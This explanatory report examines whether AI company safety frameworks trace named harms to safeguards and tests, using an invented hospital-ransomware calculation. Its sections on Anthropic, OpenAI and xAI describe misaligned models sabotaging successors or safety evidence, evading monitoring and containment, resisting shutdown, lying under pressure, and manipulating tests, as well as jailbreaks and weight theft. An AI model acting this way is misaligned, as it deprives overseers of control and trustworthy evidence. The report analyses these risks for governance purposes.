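# Do AI safety commitments specify the harms they claim to mitigate?

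## What does it mean for a safety commitment to specify a harm?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise to reduce the risk that an advanced AI system will cause serious harm. Most name a danger and a precaution against it. For example, a company might promise that once a model can help people make biological weapons, the company will filter the model's answers and protect it from theft. How well an outsider can check this promise depends on how clearly the company explains which harm it means, who would cause it and by what steps, and which of those steps the filter would interfere with.

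AI safety commitments appear in three kinds of documents, including company safety frameworks and commitments to governments. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it often; *Published company policies*, an index by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists versions 1.0 to 3.4. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a commitment to governments to publish frameworks. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

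The remaining family consists of laws, codes and technical standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Older AI risk standards fit less well because standards bodies wrote most of them for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. With legal deadlines close, five leading developers have published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that these sometimes still lack quantitative thresholds.

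### The vocabulary of risk

Safety engineers distinguish harms from hazards. A harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software is a hazard. Many steps separate that capability from the harm, which is what happens to a patient whose operation the hospital cancels.

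A threat model describes how a harm could occur, including the actor or cause, the route, the AI capability that the route depends on, and the outcome. A threat scenario is one concrete instance of a threat model, set out as a sequence of steps. The term "threat model" comes from cybersecurity and implies an attacker. Some AI risks have no clear threat actor, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "risk pathway modeling" instead. Companies still use the older term for risks that don't require an attacker. For example, METR lists automated AI research among the most common threat models in their policies, and the concern there is the pace of AI development.

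The other terms concern what a company does about a risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard (many documents prefer "mitigation") is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Risk tolerance is the most risk the company says it will accept, ideally stated as a severity and a probability. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

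### The chain from harm to residual risk

A commitment is traceable when a reader can follow each safeguard back to a stated harm, and each stated harm forward to a safeguard and a test of it. The full chain has eight links, which the table fills in for one invented case. The arithmetic further on uses the same case.

| Link | What the reader needs to know | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What damage, to whom, how bad | Ransomware shuts a mid-sized hospital's systems; losses of $4 million |
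| Actor or cause | Who or what sets it off | Criminal groups of modest technical skill |
| Route | The steps, and the target | Deceptive email to staff, entry to the network, encryption of records |
| Capability | What the model contributes | Writing malicious code and adapting it to the target |
| Threshold | How much ability calls for a safeguard | The model completes half of a fixed set of malware tasks |
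| Safeguard | Which step it interrupts | A filter that refuses requests for such code |
| Test | How anyone knows that it does | Testers with the skill and patience of such groups try to get the code |
| Residual risk | What is left over | Expected losses per year with the filter running |

Companies have concentrated on the middle rows. Murray and colleagues observe that developers set capability thresholds, assign mitigations to them and run evaluations, but set no thresholds for the risk itself. Readers therefore learn when a mitigation applies, but much less about the harm it is meant to reduce.

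Nobody can expect a company to complete such a table for every conceivable attack. Murray and colleagues sorted cyberattacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack), which gave 560 possible combinations. They kept the cases supported by past incidents and plausibility, and dropped others, such as an amateur hacker attacking a well-guarded defence target. They also looked for new routes that AI might open, since past incidents are a poor guide to those. If a company names a handful of scenarios and explains why it chose them, readers can challenge the choice.

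### Where the demand for traceability comes from

Medical device makers have worked under this kind of requirement for years through ISO 14971, an international standard whose 2007 edition Malaysia adopted unchanged as Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009). A manufacturer must keep a risk management file that links each identified hazard to the analysis of the risk, the evaluation of whether it needs reducing, the implementation and verification of the control measures, and the judgement on any residual risk. For example, if an infusion pump could deliver too much of a drug, an inspector should be able to use the file to find the alarm meant to control that hazard and the record of the alarm's test.

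Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the 2019 edition, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that without traceability a manufacturer cannot show that it has addressed every hazard and controlled every risk. Two of the requirements van Vroonhoven describes also apply well to AI. First, one hazard can lead to different hazardous situations through different sequences of events, and the manufacturer must treat these as separate risks. A heading such as "cyber misuse" in an AI framework combines such risks. Second, the manufacturer must check that each control is in place and that it is effective.

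Computer security is a better model for harms caused by attackers, because attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to safeguards. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products (2022 edition), starts from a list of threats. The developer derives security objectives from the threats, then derives specific requirements for the product from the objectives. Each requirement must trace back to at least one objective, so that there are "no spurious" requirements, and each objective must have at least one requirement that traces to it. The developer must then do the harder work of justifying the tracing, by showing that if the product meets all the requirements under an objective, it achieves that objective.

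The Common Criteria also tie the rigor of the test to the strength of the attacker. In their example of a mismatch, a developer lists a very capable attacker among the threats but requires little or no analysis of the product's vulnerabilities. An AI company would be making the same mistake if it published concerns about state-backed hackers but tested its filters only with a fixed list of offensive questions.

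The comparison is limited because a pump has an intended use, and its maker can hope to list most of what might go wrong with it. A general-purpose model performs a wide range of tasks, and Touzet and colleagues stress that its developers have no blueprint of its internal logic, because they train the model rather than specify it by hand. The list of hazards will therefore stay open, and a company should not claim that its list is complete. It should still finish the chain for any harm it has already named.

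### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) turns the chain into a rule that a company could follow day to day. The company first sets a risk tolerance. It then chooses a risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of how large a risk is, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. It also chooses a control indicator, which is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of interactions per month in which users bypass the model's restrictions. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguard must reach the control threshold.

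Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, using Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. If a model scores 60% on it (the risk threshold), the company must maintain level 3 security on a published scale (the control threshold) to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage under 1% a year (the tolerance). Fixing any two of these determines the third. If the company cannot reach the control threshold, they say it should pause development.

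Specifying a harm depends largely on stating a tolerance for it, which is the part companies find easiest to omit. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with no stated tolerance still has one, implicit in the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot examine it, and that a written tolerance makes any later weakening visible. The tolerance can be stated in words rather than as a sum of money. For now, Campos and colleagues accept a description of the harm with a probability attached, such as a 10% yearly ceiling on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

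They acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below a given tolerance, because the field still does not understand in detail how the harms would occur. Much of the knowledge that the scheme would require of a company does not yet exist.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is made up. The structure follows Murray and colleagues, who build the risk of deliberate misuse from four factors:

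expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attack 10 hospitals a year, for 200 attempts in total. Without any AI model, 2% of attempts succeed. With the model's help, 5% do. Each success costs $4 million. The expected harm is then $16 million a year without the model (200 × 0.02 × $4 million) and $40 million with it (200 × 0.05 × $4 million). The $24 million difference is the marginal risk as Murray and colleagues define it, the risk added when attackers use AI. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors. Marginal risk in that narrower sense is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose, which would be less than $24 million if the groups could get similar help elsewhere.

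The company now installs its filter, which denies the model's help in 80% of attempts. If the blocked gangs carry on with their old tools, their 160 attempts still succeed 2% of the time and cost $12.8 million. The 40 unblocked attempts cost $8 million, so the residual risk is $20.8 million. Taking a fifth of the original $40 million would give a residual risk of only $8 million, but that wrongly assumes that blocked gangs give up. It would mean the filter had pushed hospital ransomware below its level before the model existed.

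The 80% figure also depends on gangs giving up after one refusal. Suppose each gang tries up to ten wordings of a request and, for simplicity, that the filter's chance of catching each one is independent of the rest. The chance that the filter catches all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so each gang has about an 89% chance of getting the model's help. A gang that has stolen a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

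| Situation | Share of attempts with the model's help | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | $16.0 million |
| Model, no filter | 100% | $40.0 million |
| Filter, one try per attempt | 20% | $20.8 million |
| Filter, up to ten tries per attempt | 89% | $37.4 million |
| Stolen copy of the model | 100% | $40.0 million |

The filter is the same in the last three rows, so a block rate means little until the company says who is trying to get past it and how.

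A tolerance determines how effective the filter must be. If the company will accept losses of $25 million a year, the filter must stop at least 62.5% of attempts, so a filter that stops 80% passes. If the next model raises the gangs' chance of success to 10%, the required rate rises to about 86%. The same filter, still stopping 80% of attempts, now leaves losses of $28.8 million a year and fails. This example illustrates the three-way relation that Campos and colleagues describe.

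The sentence "we use robust filters" gives no block rate, so the residual risk in this setting could be anywhere from $16 million to $40 million. It also doesn't specify an attacker, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies. Murray and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts that use words like "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and none appears, someone can find the error, but a prediction of a "significant" rise is compatible with nearly any outcome.

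Real estimates are much rougher than this arithmetic suggests. Data on harms from AI are scarce, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges and combine them by simulation into a spread of outcomes. To test one reviewer, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he is only one expert, and his field, cybersecurity, has many past cases. Estimates have no AI-free baseline to start from when the risk is a model escaping its developers' control, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method extends to diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. A company may reasonably decline to publish a dollar figure for such risks, but it can still say which harm, cause and route it has in mind without giving a number.

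### Specified, tied, effective

Arguments about safety commitments often conflate three questions: whether the harm is specified, whether the safeguard is tied to it, and whether the safeguard works. Any combination of answers is possible. A company may describe the hospital attack in detail but offer only a general promise of responsible development against it. It may run a filter whose block rate holds up under every test, while the scenario it fears most begins with the theft of the model, which the filter does not prevent. Or it may write a vague framework and still protect its models well, because its staff do more than the framework requires.

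Computer security distinguishes between whether a safeguard is tied to a threat and whether it works. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) calls controls "sufficient" if they would counter the threats provided they do what their makers claim, and "correct" if they actually do what their makers claim. A reader can assess sufficiency by argument, using the threat model and a description of the safeguard, before the company has trained any model. Assessing correctness requires evidence from tests by people who resemble the attacker and a record of what happened in use.

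A test result is evidence about a harm only if there is an established link between the safeguard and that harm. If a company reports a 99% block rate without establishing this link, it has only described how its filter performs. Even a flawless argument linking the safeguard to the harm, if untested, shows only what would have to be true for the harm to stay within tolerance.

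## Which harms do company frameworks name, and which safeguards answer them?

Companies revise their frameworks often, so any reading of them needs a date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was current when the company last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as its newest. OpenAI's newest published framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still using the 2025 version in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's top level for cybersecurity.

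### How severe a harm has to be

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) sets a much lower threshold of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

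Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". The term refers to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. Google DeepMind writes of harm "at severe scale", also without a figure.

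These differences are large. In the invented ransomware case, each successful attack on a hospital cost $4 million. It would take slightly more than 250 such attacks to pass xAI's dollar figure and at least 50,000 to reach OpenAI's, if "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion. The same calculation isn't possible for Anthropic.

OpenAI says it set a high bar for its framework so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic likewise points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for those harms. A reader has to look outside the frameworks to learn what either company will do about a wave of hospital ransomware.

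### Anthropic: four thresholds and a plan for each

The core of Anthropic's policy is a table with three columns: a capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan for models that reach it, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry recommendations, so of the three columns, only the plan column shows what it has promised. The plans vary greatly in detail.

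Company frameworks cover known chemical and biological weapons most fully. The concern is that a model could significantly help a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Such people could get that help by using a developer's products or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run it).

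Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections against misuse of its products. These include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, which Anthropic undertakes to keep at least as robust as its first such system, the Constitutional Classifiers. This standard is relative but usable, since a later system that outsiders broke more easily would plainly fail it. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated in May also includes an older, non-binding description of how the layers of protection work together. Access rules decide who gets which version, classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower monitoring looks for what the classifiers missed, and a response team patches newly found jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's restrictions). The slower layers matter because an attacker who keeps rewording a request also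 gives the monitors more chances to notice.

Anthropic's plan covers theft in much less detail, mentioning only "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic gave its reasoning in a May 2025 entry in the policy's changelog, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. At this level, it feared harm from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much.

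This is a good example of tracing because Anthropic used the threat model to decide which attackers a safeguard could ignore, and readers can dispute that decision. They could object, for example, that a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic would need to argue that such a thief is very unlikely, and it only partly does so in the changelog entry.

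In February 2026, Anthropic also set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all participants in its bug bounties combined. These bounties pay outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated attacker, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September 2026, and met the goal in October. This shows that Anthropic has become good at finding jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how often a real attacker would get through.

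#### Novel weapons

Anthropic describes its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons with unusual care. The model must be able to stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. It must help a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from top programmes to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic measures the model's contribution against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as AI models improve.

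The plan is weaker than this description calls for. Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying pathways, and advise policymakers on early detection and response. It recommends stronger protections for the industry, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. It says this would probably mean security around level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

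So the attacker has changed from a science graduate to a funded team of experts, while the minimum Anthropic promises has stayed the same. The Common Criteria warn against this kind of mismatch. Anthropic may well do more, since "at least as strong" permits it, but the policy doesn't commit it to.

#### Misaligned systems

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act alone and use subterfuge. Anthropic fears that such systems could cause harm through sabotage. It thinks this is most relevant in the near term inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

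Anthropic defines this harm as an irreversible and substantial rise in the odds of a later global catastrophe. The definition is unusual because nobody is injured when the harm occurs. It makes sense for sabotage that might go unnoticed for years, but the severity of a change in odds is hard to judge when no one has estimated the odds beforehand.

Anthropic's own commitment on sabotage is to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk in its risk reports. It lists the measures that could stop sabotage as recommendations for the industry. These include code review, limits on what models can access inside the company, and monitoring of their behaviour. Anthropic expects to meet these recommendations but does not guarantee that it will, because models may become able to detect and manipulate tests.

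In practice, Anthropic does more than its policy promises. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on specific sabotage pathways, automated monitoring and barriers that block a model's actions. These sections describe current practices, and under the policy Anthropic may depart from them if it tracks and reports the change. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk.

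#### Automated research

The threshold for automated research is the most quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

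The doubling counts if Anthropic either observes it or expects it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic is much less precise about the harm. It warns of threats to international security and rapid disruption of the global balance of power, in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but doesn't say who would disrupt the balance or how. It also notes that faster AI research could bring on all its other listed threats very quickly.

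Anthropic's plan for this threshold is nevertheless the longest of the four. The company will fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for signs of trouble, assess its models' alignment, improve its own jailbreak testing, and publish the findings with at least one outside review. These measures address stolen models, malicious staff, misaligned models and misuse by customers. None of them slows research or stops one country or company from using it to gain a dangerous lead. Anthropic does promise elsewhere in the policy to delay development under certain conditions that depend on its competitors.

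The jailbreak testing also seems to be in the wrong place. It appears under automated research, but Anthropic's goal for it concerned chemical and biological weapons, so a reader tracing safeguards to harms would look for it under those weapons.

The table has no row for cyberattacks, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all include them in their frameworks. Anthropic gives no specific reason for this in the policy. It says that the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy addresses other concerns.

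### OpenAI: safeguards for High, a halt for Critical

OpenAI starts one step earlier than Anthropic, with rules for deciding which harms belong in its framework at all. To become a "tracked category", a capability must create a risk that passes five tests:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluations can follow the capability closely.
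- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold of deaths or dollars.
- Net new: people could not already bring it about, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are plausible, and companies can measure a model's skill at writing malware, so the attacks pass two of the framework's tests. They fail the severity test unless they number in the tens of thousands. Criminals were already attacking hospitals in 2021, so the attacks also fail the "net new" test unless AI makes them much cheaper or lets people carry them out who previously couldn't. The framework therefore excludes ordinary ransomware but might cover a huge automated wave of it.

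The plausibility test is valuable for traceability because OpenAI must describe a route to the harm before it can track a category. The last test deliberately excludes slow harms that society could repair. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, but OpenAI did not say which of the five it failed. The company handles political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations instead.

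Three categories passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger. The table of thresholds lists the associated harm and the safeguards for each category in separate columns.

The biological row is the most complete because it includes the actor, the model's contribution and the outcome. At the High level, the model gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat, and the harm is more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups. At the Critical level, the model helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process for a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI says this could cause millions of deaths.

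The cybersecurity row is less complete. A model at the High threshold removes bottlenecks that limit attacks, which OpenAI says may upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This is a change in conditions rather than a harm, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, although it requires such a link before it tracks a category. OpenAI is more specific about another risk, that a model that can also act alone for long periods might get past the company's own monitoring and containment, weakening its control over every other risk.

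OpenAI lists no harm in the "risk" column for self-improvement at High. A model reaches this threshold if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI describes this as a milestone by which it needs to have made progress on safety and security. The only safeguard at this level is security controls, which might stop someone from stealing the model but don't address the acceleration that OpenAI is worried about.

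#### What the safeguards have to achieve

OpenAI's rule for choosing safeguards is close to the full chain. For each deployment, staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur and match safeguards to each. They then choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must meet. They record these decisions and the residual risk in a safeguards report. OpenAI promises to publish information about safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, but may summarise or redact it. The framework itself contains no efficacy threshold for any safeguard.

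An appendix gives examples of what could satisfy the High standard. For malicious users, OpenAI could argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitors catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. The appendix also suggests tests for each argument. Testers could record how often they get past the model's refusals with a given amount of resources, which would reveal whether a filter that stops casual attempts fails against persistent ones. To test monitoring, OpenAI could measure how quickly it patches a known jailbreak, or how many accounts testers can open without detection.

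Arguments that a model won't cause harm through misalignment include that it can't act alone, that it follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, and that it lacks the access it would need. In one proposed test, the testers may train a deliberately hostile agent or pretend to be one, and the monitors must catch nearly all its harmful behaviour. Another test checks whether a model can get past simplified, easier versions of the real security controls. If it can't, that gives some reassurance that the real controls would hold.

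These tests are much better than rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach OpenAI says it has abandoned, because a model that refuses a fixed list of questions might still answer a determined attacker. But OpenAI calls the examples illustrative and doesn't commit to any of them. It also gives the same list for every tracked category, although a safeguard that interrupts weapon-making may do little against automated hacking.

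OpenAI's framework also sets no pass mark for the test results. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an internal group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether they do. The main complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, is that it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice against either misuse or misalignment. The complaint is fair, because the framework doesn't specify, for example, whether OpenAI should release a model if testers succeed once in every 200 hours of work.

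The same post criticises OpenAI's security controls because nobody can infer a level of security from general principles. OpenAI lists layered defences, strict access controls, staff on call at all hours and independent audits. These are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't name the most capable thief they should stop, which a RAND security level would at least do.

#### The Critical level

OpenAI lists no safeguards for Critical models, the most dangerous level. In all three categories, its main instruction is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

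Halting development is a safeguard, and the most reliable way to interrupt any route to harm that depends on a more capable model. OpenAI ties the halt to a stated harm and a stated threshold, and in that respect it is clearer than most of the High standard. Its weakness is the condition for restarting. OpenAI itself writes the Critical standard that ends the halt, and the framework requires only that this standard minimise the risk sufficiently.

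OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", which do not yet meet the five tests. If a model can survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI plans to make those abilities a tracked category. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. OpenAI is open about this work being unfinished, but it has not yet tied a specific safeguard to either harm.

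OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, instead groups safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. This shows when each safeguard operates, but readers still need the 2025 table to see which harm it addresses.

### Google DeepMind: critical levels and security levels

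Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes further measures. Version 3.0, from September 2025, set such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also described a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

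Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched each of its misuse and AI research capability levels to a security level on RAND's scale. Version 3.0 recommended roughly security level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team. This ranking suggests that the company considers the theft of a research model worse than the theft of a model that helps with weapons, presumably because a research model could help the thief build much else. Readers can dispute that judgement because the levels are public.

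Security levels, however, can keep someone from taking a model but can't stop a customer from misusing it. For example, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 of its framework, it defined the danger of manipulation as a model that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with them. Most of that misuse could happen through the ordinary product, even if the weights were secure.

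To address harm through the product, Google DeepMind relies on a review before release, in which staff must show that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. It also says that it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify in advance which safeguards a model must have or how well they must work, so readers can't tell what would make the staff's argument fail.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, alongside the existing critical capability levels, and a security standard called Level 2+. It also merged misalignment with AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, considers the new levels an improvement but calls the new governance section thin, since the company still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. The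 merger also makes it harder to trace safeguards to harms, because a model that sabotages its developers and one that makes them much faster cause harm in different ways and need different safeguards.

### Meta and xAI: clear routes, few safeguards

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 follows the most logical order, starting with the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as the compromise of a well-protected corporate network or the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios that could produce it, then identifies the capabilities a model would need to contribute to those scenarios. Meta's evaluations then test for those capabilities.

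Because Meta worked backwards from harms, it had to explain why each capability was on its list. A company that starts with a capability such as "cyber skills" will find many tests of it and may never ask which of them matter. Meta could also judge a model by its contribution to a whole harm scenario, and it reserved its critical level for models that would uniquely enable one.

The word "uniquely" narrows the commitment, because a model that only makes a scenario much easier falls into the lower, high-risk level. Meta's response to both levels was mostly to limit access. It would stop development of a critical-risk model and restrict it to a small group of experts, and it would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta linked outcomes to capabilities well, but it said little about which measure would interrupt which step of a scenario.

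xAI combined its numerical definition of harm with a published pathway. For biological weapons it divided the process into stages, from planning and getting round controls on supplies to theory and laboratory methods, and said that it would restrict help at these points. It had therefore worked out where in the process a model's help would matter, which many frameworks leave to the imagination.

xAI described its safeguards in less detail. It listed refusal training, instructions to the model, and filters on requests, but said little about how these work together or who had tried to break them. It did set a threshold that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This is more than OpenAI offers, but the threshold applies to single questions. An attacker who made ten independent tries, each with a 5% chance of success, would have about a 40% chance of getting at least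 one answer. xAI also did not explain why a 5% answer rate keeps the risk of 100 deaths acceptably low, or why 10% would not.

To pass xAI's test for loss of control, a model had to score below 50% on a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. A dishonest model could plausibly be harder to control, but the framework doesn't tie this threshold to a specific harm. It describes no scenario in which lying at that rate would lead to a catastrophe and lying less often would prevent it.

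### One difference each in five other frameworks

Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere, all on METR's list of twelve companies, each handle one part of the problem differently in the texts they published in 2025.

Amazon's threshold for automated AI research is a model that could replace human researchers and thereby create severe risks, for example by speeding up work on weapons or hacking methods. This is narrower than Anthropic's concern about the balance of power, and easier to trace because weapons and hacking have their own thresholds.

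Microsoft first screens its most capable models with general tests for early signs of dangerous ability, then studies a model more deeply if the results raise concern. This screening is efficient, but its reliability depends on how well general ability predicts a model's ability to cause the particular harm.

NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale among its frontier risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI would probably exclude this harm because it is neither new nor instantaneous. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, goes further than NVIDIA and concentrates on harms its customers could face now, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. These harms are less dramatic than a pandemic but much easier to trace, because people have seen them happen and can test safeguards on real cases.

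The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It analyses each risk by the setting where people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables it. Including the setting is useful because the same model can be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with access to a hospital network. A capability threshold alone would not distinguish the two cases.

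### Tracing the harms and safeguards

The table traces the main harms through the five frameworks with the most relevant material. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's levels. The entries for Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 texts.

| Framework | Harm named | Route given | Safeguard tied to it | Test of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attack with a known chemical or biological weapon | People with basic training use the product or steal the model | Classifiers, access controls, monitoring; unspecified security controls | Red-teaming and bug bounties |
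| Anthropic | Attack with a novel weapon, at least as bad as COVID-19 | A well-funded team uses the model in place of a leading specialist | At least the same protections, on more uses; advice to policymakers | No separate test |
| Anthropic | Higher odds of a later global catastrophe | An AI system sabotages its successors or the safety evidence | A promise to report; barriers appear only as industry recommendations | Findings in risk reports |
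| Anthropic | Disruption of international security | AI makes research much faster | Security research, logging, alignment assessments; nothing that limits speed | Outside review; comparison with bug bounties |
| OpenAI | More frequent biological or chemical terror attacks (High) | Novices get help with known threats | Refusals, monitoring, vetted access, security | Several suggested, with no pass mark |
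| OpenAI | Millions of deaths from a novel biological threat (Critical) | An expert uses the model, or the model completes the work | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | None |
| OpenAI | More and larger cyberattacks (High) | Attackers automate their work, or a model evades its controls | As for biological threats, plus safeguards against misalignment | Hostile test agents, trials of containment |
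| OpenAI | Cyber catastrophe (Critical) | The model finds and uses new flaws in critical systems | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | None |
| OpenAI | Loss of oversight as AI improves itself | Research outpaces the company's controls | Security only at High; halt at Critical | Security audits at High |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | People misuse the model or steal it | Security levels; review before release | Internal review, with no fixed pass mark |
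| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes | Outcome, then scenario, then enabling capability | Withhold release or stop development | Fresh assessment of the remaining risk |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Stages of weapon development | Refusals and filters, briefly described | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

Company frameworks connect harms to safeguards most completely for biological weapons, partly because the route to harm is well understood and passes through a model's answers, which a company can filter. The connection is weaker when the model itself causes the harm or when the harm comes from the pace of AI progress.

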